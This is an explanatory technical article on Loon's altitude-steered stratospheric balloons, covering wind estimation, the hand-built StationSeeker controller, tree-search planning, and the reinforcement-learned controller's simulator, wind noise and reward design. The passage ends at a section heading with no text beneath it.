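# Reinforcement-learned navigation of Loon's stratospheric balloons and its safety layer

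## What did a Loon balloon have to do, and why was it hard?

Loon, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, flew balloons carrying mobile-phone base stations through the stratosphere, about 20 km above the ground. People underneath could connect to them with ordinary 4G phones. The project began in 2011 with a weather balloon and off-the-shelf radio parts. In 2017 it gave emergency coverage to tens of thousands of people in flooded parts of Peru and to 200,000 in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, and in 2020 it opened its first commercial network, in Kenya. Alphabet closed the company in 2021 without having found a way to make the service profitable. *Loon Library* (Alexander, Alvidrez and colleagues, 2021) is a long engineering account of how the balloons, radios and software worked.

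A Loon balloon drifted with the wind, and its operators could control only its altitude. (A few late vehicles also carried a propeller, which added less than 1 m/s of sideways speed.) Changing altitude allowed some steering, because stratospheric winds often blow in different directions at different altitudes. Candido (2019), in *1 Million Hours of Stratospheric Flight*, likened the balloon to a submarine because it moves up or down until it meets a favorable current, and repeats this thousands of times in its life. Candido was Loon's chief technology officer and had built much of its navigation software.

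Loon first expected to let tens of thousands of balloons drift around the globe, spaced so that one was always overhead. By 2017 its software could bring a balloon to a chosen region, keep it there for long periods and bring it back after the wind had carried it off, so the company could plan for far smaller fleets. Each further improvement in steering reduced the number of extra balloons Loon needed to make up for those that wandered or blew away, sometimes for days. Alexander and colleagues give the example of an area that four balloons could cover if they hovered in place. Loon might have to assign 20, 40 or more to that area to be reasonably sure of meeting an 80% availability target.

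### Air in, air out

Loon used superpressure balloons, which are sealed and can float for months because their volume is nearly fixed and their internal pressure stays above that of the surrounding air. Each balloon's outer envelope was a pumpkin-shaped shell of clear plastic held in by strong cords. A second bag inside it, the ballonet, held helium. The air between the ballonet and the envelope served as ballast.

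A balloon floats at the altitude where its average density equals that of the surrounding air. Since the envelope barely stretches, adding air to it adds weight without adding volume, and the balloon sinks until it reaches air dense enough to carry it. Letting air out makes the balloon rise. The altitude control system (ACS), a pump and a valve at the bottom of the balloon, added and released the air.

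Loon's engineers measured altitude by air pressure, in pascals. A balloon's typical ceiling was at 5,000 to 6,000 Pa, about a twentieth of the pressure at sea level, and its floor was at 10,000 to 11,000 Pa. The band between them was about 4 km deep, from roughly 20 km down to 16 km. The air at the floor is roughly twice as dense as the air at the ceiling, so a balloon had to take in a lot of air as ballast to descend from one to the other. The Plover, the type Loon flew from 2017 to 2021, had a volume of 1,840 cubic meters and a total mass of 145 kg. A rough calculation from the gas laws, assuming air at −55 °C, gives close to 150 kg of ballast for a full descent, so the pump had to draw in about the vehicle's own weight in very thin air.

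Every steering decision had to account for how slowly a balloon changed altitude and how far the wind carried it in the meantime. Crossing its full altitude range took a balloon about two to four hours, according to Alexander and colleagues. In a 5 m/s wind, which is gentle for the stratosphere, it would drift 54 km in three hours.

Descending also took much more energy than ascending. To descend, the pump, a turbine that spun at up to 60,000 revolutions a minute, had to force air into an envelope whose pressure was already higher than that outside. To ascend, the valve only had to open and let air escape. The energy needed to ascend was negligible, according to the documentation of the Balloon Learning Environment (BLE), an open-source balloon simulator that Google researchers published after Loon closed.

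All of the balloon's energy came from the sun. The version in commercial service carried six solar panels with a peak output of 1,350 W and batteries that held 3.3 to 3.6 kWh. There are no clouds at that height, so Loon could predict the day's supply well, but at night the balloon ran on its batteries until morning. The pump shared them with heaters, flight electronics, satellite links and the phone equipment the balloon was flown to carry. A steering choice that was sensible at noon could therefore be a poor one at dusk. Rising in the evening to try a higher wind used almost no energy, but coming back down before sunrise would use charge that the balloon might not be able to spare.

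### How well anyone knew the wind

Steering by altitude works only if the controller has a fair idea of which wind blows where, and in the stratosphere nobody has a very good one. Lower down, airliners report wind and temperature as they fly, and weather stations cover the ground. At Loon's altitudes there are occasional weather balloons and little else. Forecasts for those levels come out of heavy processing of very sparse measurements, and they are too smooth: a forecast may show the wind strengthening steadily across a whole country where the real wind rises, drops and swings about. (For simulated flights Loon put some of this roughness back artificially, as "wind noise".)

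Some of the missing detail comes from gravity waves, ripples in the atmosphere that storms and mountains set off. These waves can travel hundreds of miles downwind and turn the wind by as much as 90 degrees in each wave period, which lasts from five minutes to 20 hours. Weather models could not predict them.

Loon measured forecast errors by comparing the predicted winds with those its balloons met. Each error was the length of the vector difference between the predicted and actual winds, so it included mistakes in both speed and direction. For Loon's main source, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the mean error was about 4.5 m/s even for the present moment, which required no prediction, and grew to about 7 m/s for a forecast ten days ahead. An error of 4.5 m/s, if it persisted, would put a balloon almost 50 km from its expected position after three hours. ECMWF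 was the better of the two main forecasts that Loon tried; it gave winds at 15 levels within the balloons' range, compared with two or three in the American one.

Loon observed winds directly only at a balloon's position and along the path it had already flown (Candido, 2020, *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*). These readings came about once a minute and were far more precise than any forecast, but they gave no direct information about the air a kilometer higher.

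Loon combined the forecast with balloon measurements using a statistical model called WindGP. GP stands for Gaussian process, a method that estimates an unknown quantity throughout a space from measurements at a few points, assuming that nearby points tend to have similar values. WindGP's estimate stayed close to a recent balloon measurement at points near it in position, altitude and time, and gradually returned to the forecast farther away. If a balloon at 8,000 Pa found the wind blowing 3 m/s more to the west than forecast, the model would apply most of that correction at 7,900 Pa, less of it at 7,000 Pa, and almost none on the far side of the continent. The model also used measurements from neighboring balloons.

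Alexander and colleagues report that WindGP cut the error in the immediate forecast by over 75%. If that applies to the 4.5 m/s average, the remaining error is about 1 m/s. The 75% figure is the company's own and applies to the short term, when fresh measurements are available to correct the forecast. For the longer term, Loon used a separate technique that adjusted new forecasts based on how similar past forecasts had turned out. Its gains were much smaller, at most 12% for wind speed and 20% for direction.

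WindGP also attached a confidence to each estimate, high where a balloon had just been and low where the model relied on the forecast alone. This confidence mattered about as much for steering as the estimate itself. If the current wind is mediocre and the forecast shows a better one 2,000 Pa lower, but with low confidence, the balloon can only check by going there. The trip takes an hour or more and uses pump energy, and the better wind may not exist. But if the balloon never makes such trips, its controller must rely on forecasts that are often wrong. All of Loon's steering controllers, including the hand-built StationSeeker, had to balance exploring unknown altitudes against using the best wind already found.

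### Staying within 50 km

Station-keeping means staying within a set distance of a point on the ground. In Loon's published tests, that distance was 50 km, measured horizontally. The score, TWR50 ("time within range"), was the share of flight time a balloon spent within that distance. A balloon that spends 36 hours of a two-day flight within range has a TWR50 of 75%.

The measure is easy to understand and close to what a phone company would pay for, but it is coarse. A balloon 51 km away scores the same as one 500 km away, although the nearer one may be back within the hour and the other may need days. The measure also leaves out the energy a balloon used to stay in range. The score depends on the winds as well as the controller, because in some seasons and regions the winds at every reachable altitude blow the same way and no sequence of climbs and descents will hold a balloon in place.

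Even in good conditions, a station-keeping balloon kept moving. It drifted across the circle on one wind, then changed altitude and drifted back on another. When Loon first tested automated station-keeping, Candido recalls, the balloon flew figure 8s all day, a pattern nobody had programmed, and was still there the next morning.

The steering controller, the software that decided whether a single balloon should ascend, descend or stay, was the lowest of three levels in Loon's navigation system. At the top level, programs called dispatchers assigned each balloon a destination and sometimes an arrival time, for example so that balloons would cross Kenya one after another when the winds there all blew the same way. Cartographer, the middle level, turned global wind forecasts into route maps. In their basic form, these maps listed how many days a balloon would probably need to reach a given destination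 from each spot on the globe. On a long journey, a steering controller used only the part of the map around its balloon and searched the winds within reach for one that led toward a lower number. When the balloon neared its service area, the dispatcher replaced the map with a fixed point on the ground, and station-keeping began. Flight engineers supervised the fleet around the clock and could override the automation, but they mostly let it fly the balloons.

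### Too many plans to check

A balloon has three possible actions at each decision, which makes too many plans to try them all in a simulator and pick the best. Candido estimated that there are something like 3 to the power 960, a number with 459 digits. The exponent is the number of decisions in a row, which would be one every three minutes over two days, the length of a practice flight in the Balloon Learning Environment. The count assumes that each plan has a single known result, but the result depends on which winds the balloon meets.

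A navigation problem can be manageable even with an astronomical number of possible routes. A car's navigation system finds the shortest route between two cities without listing them all, because the best way onward from a junction doesn't depend on how the car got there. Cartographer used the same approach. It divided the globe into cells, simulated six-hour drifts from each cell at a range of altitudes, and worked backwards from the destination, so it handled each cell only once per time step, however many routes passed through it.

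The shortcut helps much less with station-keeping. A balloon's options depend on its position, altitude, battery charge and the time until sunrise. They also depend on which altitudes it has recently visited, because the wind estimate can be trusted there. Two balloons at the same position with different recent histories are therefore in different situations, so few plans can be merged.

Loon used search-based planners for years. One of them, the Very Simple Planner, accounted for how fast the balloon could climb and how much power it had. It looked eight to ten hours ahead, beyond which there were too many branches to search. According to Alexander and colleagues, a worse problem than this short horizon was that the search treated the forecast winds as certain. It tended to find plans that worked very well in exactly those winds but failed when the real ones differed slightly. More computing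 power would let such a planner look further ahead, but it would not make the plans less sensitive to forecast errors.

### Policy, reward and value

The alternative that Loon eventually adopted was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. Its vocabulary is small. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation; for a balloon, the situation includes position, altitude, battery charge and the wind estimates with their confidences, and the action is to ascend, descend or stay. The *reward* is a number the learner receives after each action, and the aim of training is a policy that accumulates as much of it as possible. *Discounting* means that later rewards count for less than early ones: each step into the future multiplies the reward by a factor between 0 and 1, usually written γ (gamma). The *value* of a situation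 is the discounted total that a policy can expect from there on,

V = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ for the second, and so on.

In an invented example, a balloon is 45 km from its station and drifting slowly outwards. The reward is 1 for each hour inside the 50 km circle and 0 for each hour outside. If the balloon stays at its altitude, it will remain in range for three more hours and then drift out. If it descends, it must first pass through a layer of faster outward wind, which takes it out of range for the second and third hours. Below that layer, the wind blows back toward the station, and the balloon is in range again from the fourth hour to the eighth.

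| Action | Rewards, hour by hour | Plain sum | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 2.71 | 1.75 |
| Descend | 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 3.99 | 1.24 |

Descending is clearly better when γ is 0.9, but when γ is 0.5 the returning wind is too far off to matter much, and the learner would stay put and lose the balloon. A controller for a vehicle that needs hours to change altitude has to be trained with γ high enough that rewards arriving hours later still count.

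Each number in the last two columns is the value of an action rather than of a situation. It is the expected result if the balloon takes that action now. Candido describes the learned version of such a table, the Q-function, as a representation of how good each action is in the current situation. Given a good Q-function, the policy is to take the action with the highest number, so the program doesn't need to search through future plans during the flight.

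The example so far assumes that the returning wind is there. If the wind is only forecast, the value of descending is an average over both possibilities. If the balloon would get only its one hour in range without that wind, then at γ = 0.9 descending beats staying only when the chance of finding the wind is above about 57%. The simple reward also leaves out the battery charge that the pump uses on the way down. Counting it would raise that threshold, most of all at night.

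## How did the hand-built controller choose an altitude?

StationSeeker was the station-keeping version of an algorithm called Seeker. Seeker scored every altitude a balloon could reach, sent the balloon to the highest-scoring one, and recalculated whenever new wind data arrived. Loon's engineers designed the scoring formula so that a balloon that always followed the highest score would fly sensibly over hours and days, even though Seeker did not plan a sequence of moves.

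### From wind estimates to a score

Seeker began with the balloon's current range of usable altitudes, which depended on temperature and on wear to the envelope and pump. It divided this range into slices of about 50 Pa, so a balloon that could move between 5,500 and 10,500 Pa had about 100 slices.

For each slice, Seeker used the expected heading error and the level of confidence in that estimate, both from WindGP, the model that blended forecasts with balloon measurements. The heading error is the angle between the direction the wind would carry the balloon and the direction of the station. It is 0° for a wind blowing straight at the station and 180° for a wind blowing directly away from it.

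Seeker combined the two into a score that Loon called the promise:

V(x) = k · (1 − C(x)) + (C(x) + ε) · G(x)

Here x is the altitude and C is the confidence, from 0 to 1. G is the "goodness" of the estimated wind, roughly from 0 to 1. Far from the station, G depends mainly on the heading error. The constants k and ε (epsilon) are set by hand, and ε is tiny. The equation is reconstructed from Alexander and colleagues' description of its terms and its behavior at low and high confidence, so Loon's own version may place ε differently.

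The first term rewards exploration by adding k to the score of an altitude where the wind is unknown and nothing where the wind is certain. The second term rewards exploitation, meaning the use of a wind already known to be good. It gives the wind's goodness almost full weight when confidence is high and almost none when confidence is low. The small ε breaks ties among unexplored altitudes, so the balloon goes first to the one with the best forecast.

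Rearranging the formula makes the role of k clearer:

V(x) = k + C(x) · (G(x) − k) + ε · G(x)

A completely unexplored altitude scores about k. Confidence raises the score of a wind with goodness above k and lowers the score of a wind below it, so k sets how good a known wind must be before the balloon stops looking for a better one. A high k keeps the balloon searching even when it already has a usable wind, while a low k lets it stay in a poor one.

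### An example with three altitudes

As an invented example, suppose a balloon is at 8,000 Pa, far from its station, in a wind that carries it neither closer nor farther away. Suppose also that goodness falls linearly from 1 at a heading error of 0° to 0 at 180°, k is 0.6, and ε is 0.02. A known wind then meets the standard if its heading error is below 72°.

| Altitude | Heading error | Goodness | Confidence | Exploration term | Exploitation term | Promise |
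|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 Pa (higher up) | 54° | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 8,000 Pa (current) | 90° | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 9,500 Pa (lower down) | 126° | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.58 |

Seeker sends the balloon up to 7,000 Pa, where the forecast wind is fairly good but uncertain. On the way, the balloon measures the wind, and WindGP updates its estimates.

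If the wind at 7,000 Pa turns out to have a heading error of only 36°, its goodness is 0.80. With confidence now at 0.95, its promise rises to 0.81. A completely unexplored altitude can score at most 0.62, so the balloon stays at 7,000 Pa.

If the heading error is 117° instead, the promise of 7,000 Pa drops to 0.37. The measurement at 8,000 Pa is now an hour old, so confidence there is down to 0.80 and that altitude scores 0.53. The unexplored altitude at 9,500 Pa still scores 0.58, so Seeker sends the balloon down past 8,000 Pa to that altitude. The forecast wind at 9,500 Pa is worse than the mediocre wind measured at 8,000 Pa, but the altitude scores higher because the forecast could easily be wrong.

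### Making exploration cheaper

The descent in this example covers 2,500 Pa. At 1,000 Pa an hour, it would take two and a half hours, and the balloon would have to run its pump to take in air. The original formula accounts for neither the time nor the pumping. Loon's engineers changed the formula twice to discourage such trips.

The controller first subtracted a penalty from each altitude's score based on its distance from the current altitude. In the example, 9,500 Pa scores less than 0.05 higher than 8,000 Pa. If the penalty for the longer move is 0.05 larger than for the shorter one, the balloon goes back to 8,000 Pa. The penalty only roughly approximated energy use, because distance alone does not distinguish a descent, which uses a lot of energy, from a climb, which uses little.

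The other change discouraged balloons from making long journeys to learn about a very small part of the altitude range. Loon replaced the confidence at each altitude with what it called flattened confidence, the average confidence over the air between the balloon and that altitude. A trip through air the balloon had already measured then earned little credit for exploration, even if the balloon had not measured the air at its destination.

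In the example, suppose confidence averages 0.88 between 7,000 and 8,000 Pa, which the balloon has just crossed, and 0.45 between 8,000 and 9,500 Pa. The flattened confidence for the whole descent is about 0.62. That lowers the score of 9,500 Pa from 0.58 to 0.42, while 8,000 Pa scores 0.52, so the balloon returns to 8,000 Pa, where it has already measured the wind. On the first move, the air between 8,000 and 7,000 Pa was mostly unmeasured, and with flattened confidence the controller would still have sent the balloon up to measure it.

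Loon also considered separating exploration from ordinary flight. *Selection between Explore Mode and Control Mode for Aerial Vehicle* (Bonawitz and Mathe, 2020), a Loon patent application that goes back to a 2015 filing, describes a system with two modes. In explore mode, the balloon visits a series of altitudes and records their winds. In control mode, the system uses those records to choose an altitude, and the balloon moves there. The system can choose a mode based on how far recorded winds differ from predicted ones, whether the balloon is serving customers, or how much energy it has stored. In one version, the balloon explores only when its stored energy is at or above a threshold, whereas Seeker's promise formula has no such condition. The application does not show that Loon flew balloons this way. Seeker did not need separate modes because its formula weighed exploration against exploitation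 at every altitude.

### Close to the station

Heading error becomes a poor guide as a balloon nears the station. A balloon 200 km away that flies in a straight line with a heading error of 45° will miss the station by 141 km. From 5 km away, the same error causes a miss of 3.5 km, which hardly matters to people on the ground because a balloon can serve phones up to 30 km away. Near the station, a slow wind is better than a well-aimed one because it keeps the balloon in range longer.

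Seeker therefore gradually gave less weight to heading and more to speed as a balloon approached the station. The two counted equally at an intermediate distance, which Loon called the half-radius. Very close to the station, an altitude scored well if the balloon would move slowly there, whatever the direction.

A later version replaced the target point with a target region. The balloon's distance to the region counted as zero inside it and was otherwise the distance to the nearest point on the boundary. For each altitude, the program projected the balloon's path a few hours ahead in a straight line at the expected wind speed. It gave the highest goodness to the altitudes whose paths had the shortest average distance to the region. The confidence terms still applied, so the balloon continued to explore.

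For example, a balloon might be 40 km east of its station, with a region that extends 50 km from the station in every direction. At one altitude, a 12 m/s wind blows toward the west, straight over the station. At another, a 2 m/s wind blows toward the north. Judged by heading alone, the first wind is perfect and the second is 90° off. But over three hours, the fast wind would carry the balloon across the region and about 40 km out the other side, for an average distance of 6 km from the region. The slow wind would carry it 22 km and keep it inside the region, so its average distance would be zero. The region-based version therefore chooses the slow wind, which fits the goal of maximizing time within range.

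Loon's commonly used baseline may not have fully benefited from this change. *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) shows a simulated flight in which StationSeeker heads directly for the center of the 50 km circle and the wind then pushes it out. This suggests that this version of the controller still gave considerable weight to reaching the center.

### Why the balloons flew figure 8s

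The formula does not prescribe a shape for the flight path. The figure 8s that surprised Loon's engineers arose because the controller repeatedly chose the best altitude in winds that varied with altitude. Candido recalls that StationSeeker tended to approach the station quickly, fly past it and have to reverse.

As a balloon passes its station, the direction back to the station reverses, so a wind that had a heading error near 0° soon has one near 180°. The current altitude's score drops sharply, another altitude now scores highest, and the balloon begins to climb or descend toward it. This takes time, and the balloon drifts with the winds at the altitudes in between. Once it reaches a wind that blows back toward the station, it makes another pass, and the process repeats on the other side.

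This probably produces a figure 8 rather than a circle because the balloon has to return through the layers it has just crossed, which makes it hard to keep turning the same way, as a circle would require. Suppose the wind blows roughly west at the upper altitude, north in the middle and roughly east at the lower one. A balloon descending through these layers turns clockwise, from west through north to east. When it climbs back, it meets the same winds in reverse order and turns counterclockwise. If the upper and lower winds also blow slightly south, they cancel the northward drift during the turns, and the two passes cross in the middle. The path then has a clockwise loop at one end and a counterclockwise loop at the other.

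The balloons' paths took different shapes in other winds, but were rarely circles. Candido describes some balloons that shuttled back and forth along a line and others that flew to a point, drifted slowly away and flew straight back.

These paths kept balloons near their stations, but every overshoot led to another change of altitude, and every descent used power. Seeker chose the best altitude for the present moment, so it could not accept a slightly worse wind now to avoid a wasteful reversal three hours later.

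### Why looking ahead did not solve the problem

Some of Loon's controllers did look ahead. The Very Simple Planner (VSP) used tree search to simulate many possible sequences of moves, scored each by the balloon's progress, and followed the best. A balloon that changes altitude by 1,000 Pa an hour can't reach most altitudes within the first hour, and the farthest take about four hours. VSP accounted for this limit and the available power, which gave it an advantage over earlier controllers that ignored both.

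VSP planned eight to ten hours ahead because the number of possible action sequences grows quickly with the length of the plan. Even a planner that chose among three actions only once an hour would have 59,049 sequences to consider over ten hours and about 3.5 billion over 20. If it also allowed for two possible winds each hour, the ten-hour search would grow to about 60 million branches. VSP avoided this additional branching by planning for a single version of the wind.

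Alexander and colleagues call this kind of planning optimistic and deterministic because it underestimates how uncertain the winds are. For example, a hypothetical plan A keeps a balloon in range for nine of the next ten hours if the forecast is right, but for only two if the wind needed for the return differs slightly. Plan B gives seven hours in either case. The search picks A because it assumes the forecast is right and compares nine hours with seven. If the forecast has an even chance of being right, A averages only 5.5 hours. A is the better choice only when that chance is above 71%.

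Comparing more plans can make this worse. Among thousands of sequences, some will look excellent only because of a mistake in the forecast, and the search cannot distinguish them from plans that are good in many different winds. At Loon, this often caused trouble where navigation had to be precise. The planner also tended to act immediately on information that would almost certainly change. Loon could often reduce these problems, but only with much more computing than simpler methods needed to reach similar solutions.

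To save time, tree search usually ran on a simplified model of the balloon. Engineers had to tune this model by hand for each new type of vehicle and keep track of the different models for every balloon in flight and in simulation.

Seeker used the same imperfect forecasts, but it discounted them where confidence was low and committed only to the next altitude, so it was less vulnerable to a single wrong prediction several hours ahead. Planning may still work despite VSP's difficulties. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports that a planner that frequently revises its plan can beat Loon's learned controller in simulation.

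### StationSeeker's record

Loon kept tree search running in production, but for years a Seeker controller handled almost all automated flight. By July 2019, the fleet had flown more than 1 million hours and nearly 40 million km. Seeker didn't control all of that flight, since people often steered the balloons remotely in the early days, but few experimental controllers get nearly as much use.

Candido writes that he and many others also spent years tuning StationSeeker, drawing on a decade of work with Loon balloons. Loon and Google's first goal for their reinforcement-learning project was only to show that a machine could learn an equally good controller. They ran the longer of their two flight tests at a site over the equatorial Pacific where StationSeeker was known to perform superbly. Google later released StationSeeker with its open-source simulator, the Balloon Learning Environment,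 whose *Getting Started* guide lists the controller as a rule-based agent with good performance.

These judgments all come from Loon and Google, which had an interest in presenting the old controller as a strong baseline for the new one. The operational record is stronger evidence, because Loon relied on Seeker to keep its service running long before it had a learned controller to compare with Seeker. By 2020, however, the conventional system had become difficult to improve. Its rules were already so complicated that Candido says they made the team's heads hurt, and Loon was planning new vehicles and new kinds of service that would each have needed their own carefully tuned controller.

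## How was the learned controller trained?

As an alternative to writing more rules by hand, Loon worked quietly with Google's AI team in Montreal on Project Sleepwalk, which used reinforcement learning to train neural networks that could do StationSeeker's job. Loon named the major releases after pasta, an inside joke between Candido and his colleague Jun Gong. Cannelloni7 flew over Peru in 2019, and perciatelli44 later flew over the Pacific. Bellemare, Candido and colleagues described the method in *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, December 2020).

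The controller was a small piece of software. Loon reports in the *Loon Library* that most of the work went into the training infrastructure around it.

### Why Loon used a simulator

The controller learned by trial and error, which involves making many bad choices. One reason to train it in simulation, according to Government Technology, was that crashing real balloons would have been very costly, while a simulated balloon can crash as often as the training requires.

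Real balloons also could not have flown enough hours for training. Candido puts the learned controllers' experience at tens of millions of simulated hours, though the *Loon Library* says only "millions". Loon's whole fleet did not reach one million flight hours until 2019. Flying ten million would take 1,000 balloons more than a year of continuous flight.

Loon had records of past flights, but they showed only the winds along the paths the balloons took. If a new controller would have descended where the old one held its altitude, the records didn't include the winds it would have met. In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric looney tunes using RL*, a set of notes on the *Nature* paper, the blogger tkukurin (2020) gives this as the reason for constructing artificial winds. About ten years of data were not enough to train controllers that behaved very differently from earlier ones.

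### Forecasts that were always wrong

The simulator needed wind data for every place, altitude and time a balloon might reach. Loon started from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European forecasting center ECMWF. ECMWF runs a modern weather model over decades of old observations to fill the gaps between them, which produces a complete hourly record of the global atmosphere. However, its winds are too smooth at balloon altitudes, as they are in forecasts.

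Loon took advantage of this smoothness by giving the learner the ERA5 winds as its forecast, while the simulated balloon drifted in those winds plus wind noise. The forecast was therefore wrong on every training flight, by an amount that varied with place, altitude and time.

For example, the forecast might show a wind of 4 m/s toward the station at 9,000 Pa. In one simulated flight, noise strengthens that wind to 5 m/s. In another with the same starting date and place, noise cuts it to 1 m/s and adds a 3 m/s sideways wind. The learner has the same information in both flights when it decides whether to descend, so it can do well only by choosing an action that works well on average.

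This addresses the weakness Loon had found in tree search. In the earlier example, the search picked plan A for its nine hours in range, even though a small forecast error would cut that to two. A learner that has flown through many noisy versions of the forecast has had both results in training, so it assigns A a value somewhere between them.

Bellemare and colleagues call this technique data augmentation, a general term for making extra training examples by altering existing ones. It could turn one historical day into any number of training days.

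### How the noise worked

Rhodes and Candido (2020), in *Systems and methods for simulating wind noise models*, describe how Loon could generate such noise. Their patent covers simulated flights in general, so the settings used for Sleepwalk may have differed. They acknowledge that noise can make a simulated wind less accurate for a particular day. The noise is meant to make the wind realistic by adding local variation that a smooth record leaves out.

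The method uses simplex noise, an algorithm that generates natural-looking clouds and terrain in computer graphics. It gives a number for any latitude, longitude, altitude and time. One set of numbers changes the east–west wind and another changes the north–south wind. At each step of a flight, the simulator looks up the smooth wind at the balloon's position, adds the noise for that point and moves the balloon with the resulting wind.

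Nearby points have similar noise. In the patent's example, the noise at two points is unrelated if they are more than 600 km apart east to west, 400 km north to south, 600 Pa in altitude or six hours in time. A balloon with a range of 5,000 Pa would then have about eight layers of air with largely unrelated errors. A measurement at 8,000 Pa would help considerably in estimating the wind at 8,100 Pa but would not help at 9,000 Pa.

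Without this smoothness, the noise would hardly have affected the balloon. If the wind differs from the forecast by 4.5 m/s and the direction of the error changes at random every three minutes, the errors mostly cancel out. After three hours, the balloon is typically about 6 km from its expected position, compared with almost 50 km if the error keeps the same direction. Persistent errors also make exploration worthwhile, because a balloon that finds a good wind can still use it an hour later.

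The noise at a point depends only on the point, a few settings and a starting number called the seed, so a simulator can calculate it when needed without storing a map of the whole atmosphere. If a balloon returns to the same point at the same simulated time in a rerun, it meets the same wind. Changing the seed produces a new set of errors around the same forecast.

To calibrate the noise, engineers set its average, its variance (how widely it varies) and the distances over which it stays similar. Loon could estimate these by comparing the winds its balloons measured with the forecasts. If the east-west and north-south errors are equally large and follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of about 3.6 m/s in each direction would produce the 4.5 m/s average error that Loon found for current ECMWF winds.

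Later measurements suggest that noise of this size was also reasonable for ERA5, at least in the tropics, because it is about as large as ERA5's errors there. *Strateole 2 balloons reveal persistent errors in reanalyzed winds and trajectory calculations* (Cadiou, Plougonven and colleagues, 2026) compared ERA5 with winds measured by superpressure balloons that drifted near the equator at 18 to 21 km. The standard deviation of the errors was about 3.8 m/s for the east–west wind and 3.2 m/s for the north–south wind.

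Noise can have the right average size but the wrong pattern. Gravity waves can change the wind's direction within minutes, which noise that varies over six hours would not reproduce. Rhodes and Candido allow for several layers of noise with different settings, which could add faster variations to slowly changing errors. They also allow the settings to differ by region and season, with gradual transitions between neighboring ones.

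The average of two unrelated noises varies less than either one. If both have a standard deviation of 3 m/s, their average has a standard deviation of only 2.1 m/s. Blending alone would therefore make forecasts unusually accurate along the borders between regions, so the method scales the blended noise back up to its intended size.

The Balloon Learning Environment uses the same combination of smooth winds and noise. Greaves and Castro explain that a neural network trained on historical weather generates the smooth winds, so users do not need a huge wind archive to run the environment.

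### What went into the network

The learned controller chose an action every three minutes. Its main input was the wind column, which listed the estimated wind speed and direction at different altitudes above and below the balloon, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. As in real flights, these estimates combined the forecast with the balloon's measurements, using the same statistical approach as WindGP.

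The rest of the input described the balloon and its surroundings, including its distance from the station, its battery charge and the sun's height, which determines how soon the balloon will gain or lose solar power.

According to tkukurin, the network received wind data according to its position relative to the balloon. For example, one input might always describe the wind 1,000 Pa below the balloon, whether the balloon was at 6,000 or 8,000 Pa. What the network learned about reaching a good wind there could then apply at any altitude. If the inputs had described fixed altitudes, the network would have had to learn much the same thing separately for each starting altitude.

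The uncertainties also served as a kind of memory. The network had no record of the balloon's earlier decisions, but a low uncertainty at some altitude meant that the balloon, or a neighbor, had recently measured the wind near there. The network could therefore learn when to explore without the full history of the flight. StationSeeker used the same kind of information, but its engineers set the value of an unexplored altitude through the constant k, while the learned controller learned that value from the rewards that followed exploration.

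The network had seven layers of 600 units each, tkukurin reports. Each unit multiplied its inputs by numbers called weights, which training adjusted, then added the results and passed on the sum if it was positive and zero otherwise. The first layer took the wind column and the balloon's state as inputs, and each later layer took the outputs of the layer before it.

The final layer rated three actions (ascend, descend and stay), and the controller took the one with the highest expected value. A single choice had little effect, since a balloon that changes altitude by 1,000 Pa an hour moves only 50 Pa in the three minutes between decisions. A descent of 1,000 Pa required about 20 "descend" decisions in a row, and the controller could abandon it at any point if the measured winds were worse than expected.

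### The reward

The learner received a reward after every decision. According to *How to Drive a Balloon*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the distance-based part of the reward was highest within 50 km of the station and halved with every additional 100 km. It also dropped suddenly at the 50 km boundary. The learner received less reward when the balloon used power to pump air.

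These parts fit together as follows, where d is the distance from the station in kilometers:

r = p, if d is at most 50

r = p · c · 2^(−(d − 50)/100), if d is more than 50

The constant c sets the drop at the boundary. The power factor p is 1 when the balloon is not pumping and less than 1 when it is. The table uses illustrative values of c = 0.4 and, during pumping, p = 0.8.

| Distance from station | Reward without pumping | Reward while pumping |
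|---|---|---|
| 30 km | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 60 km | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 150 km | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Because the reward decays gradually outside the circle, the learner gets useful information long before a balloon returns. Moving from 300 km to 250 km, for example, raises the reward from 0.07 to 0.10. The simplest reward for maximizing TWR50 would have been 1 inside the circle and 0 outside, but a balloon 300 km away would then have received nothing for hours, whatever it did. The learner could not have told good decisions from bad ones until a balloon happened to return.

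The sudden drop keeps the reward for near misses from being too high. A balloon at 60 km receives 0.37. Without the drop, it would receive 0.93, almost as much as one within range, and the learner would gain little by bringing it back.

Because the power factor multiplies the whole reward, pumping lowers the reward more when the balloon is in range. With the values in the table, pumping lowers it by 0.20 per decision at 30 km but only 0.04 at 150 km. This encourages the controller to pump less near the station and more when returning from far away. An hour of pumping inside the circle lowers the reward by 4 points over 20 decisions. Ignoring discounting, pumping makes up for this loss if it gives the balloon at least 19 more minutes in range it would otherwise have spent 60 km away.

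The power factor only makes wasteful pumping less attractive, so Loon relied on a separate safety layer to protect the battery.

The reward can also favor a flight with a lower TWR50. Suppose one plan keeps a balloon in range for three of the next ten hours and then leaves it 150 km away. Another keeps it in range for four hours, after which a strong wind quickly carries it 500 km away. If the rewards are averaged within each hour and the travel time is ignored, the first plan earns 4.4 points and the second earns 4.1, so the reward favors the first even though its TWR50 is 30% rather than 40%. That may be sensible for a balloon that has to fly for months, since it will be easier to bring back from 150 km. How strongly the reward favors staying close depends on the decay rate the engineers chose.

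Every position inside the circle earns the same reward, so a balloon 49 km from its station gets as much as one directly overhead, even though a small error in the wind estimate could let it drift out. Greaves and Castro show a simulated flight in which perciatelli44 stays in range longer than StationSeeker by keeping near the edge of the circle. A reward that rose toward the center would leave a larger margin for error, but it would also encourage the balloon to use power to reach the center, as StationSeeker often did.

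### Learning the value of an action

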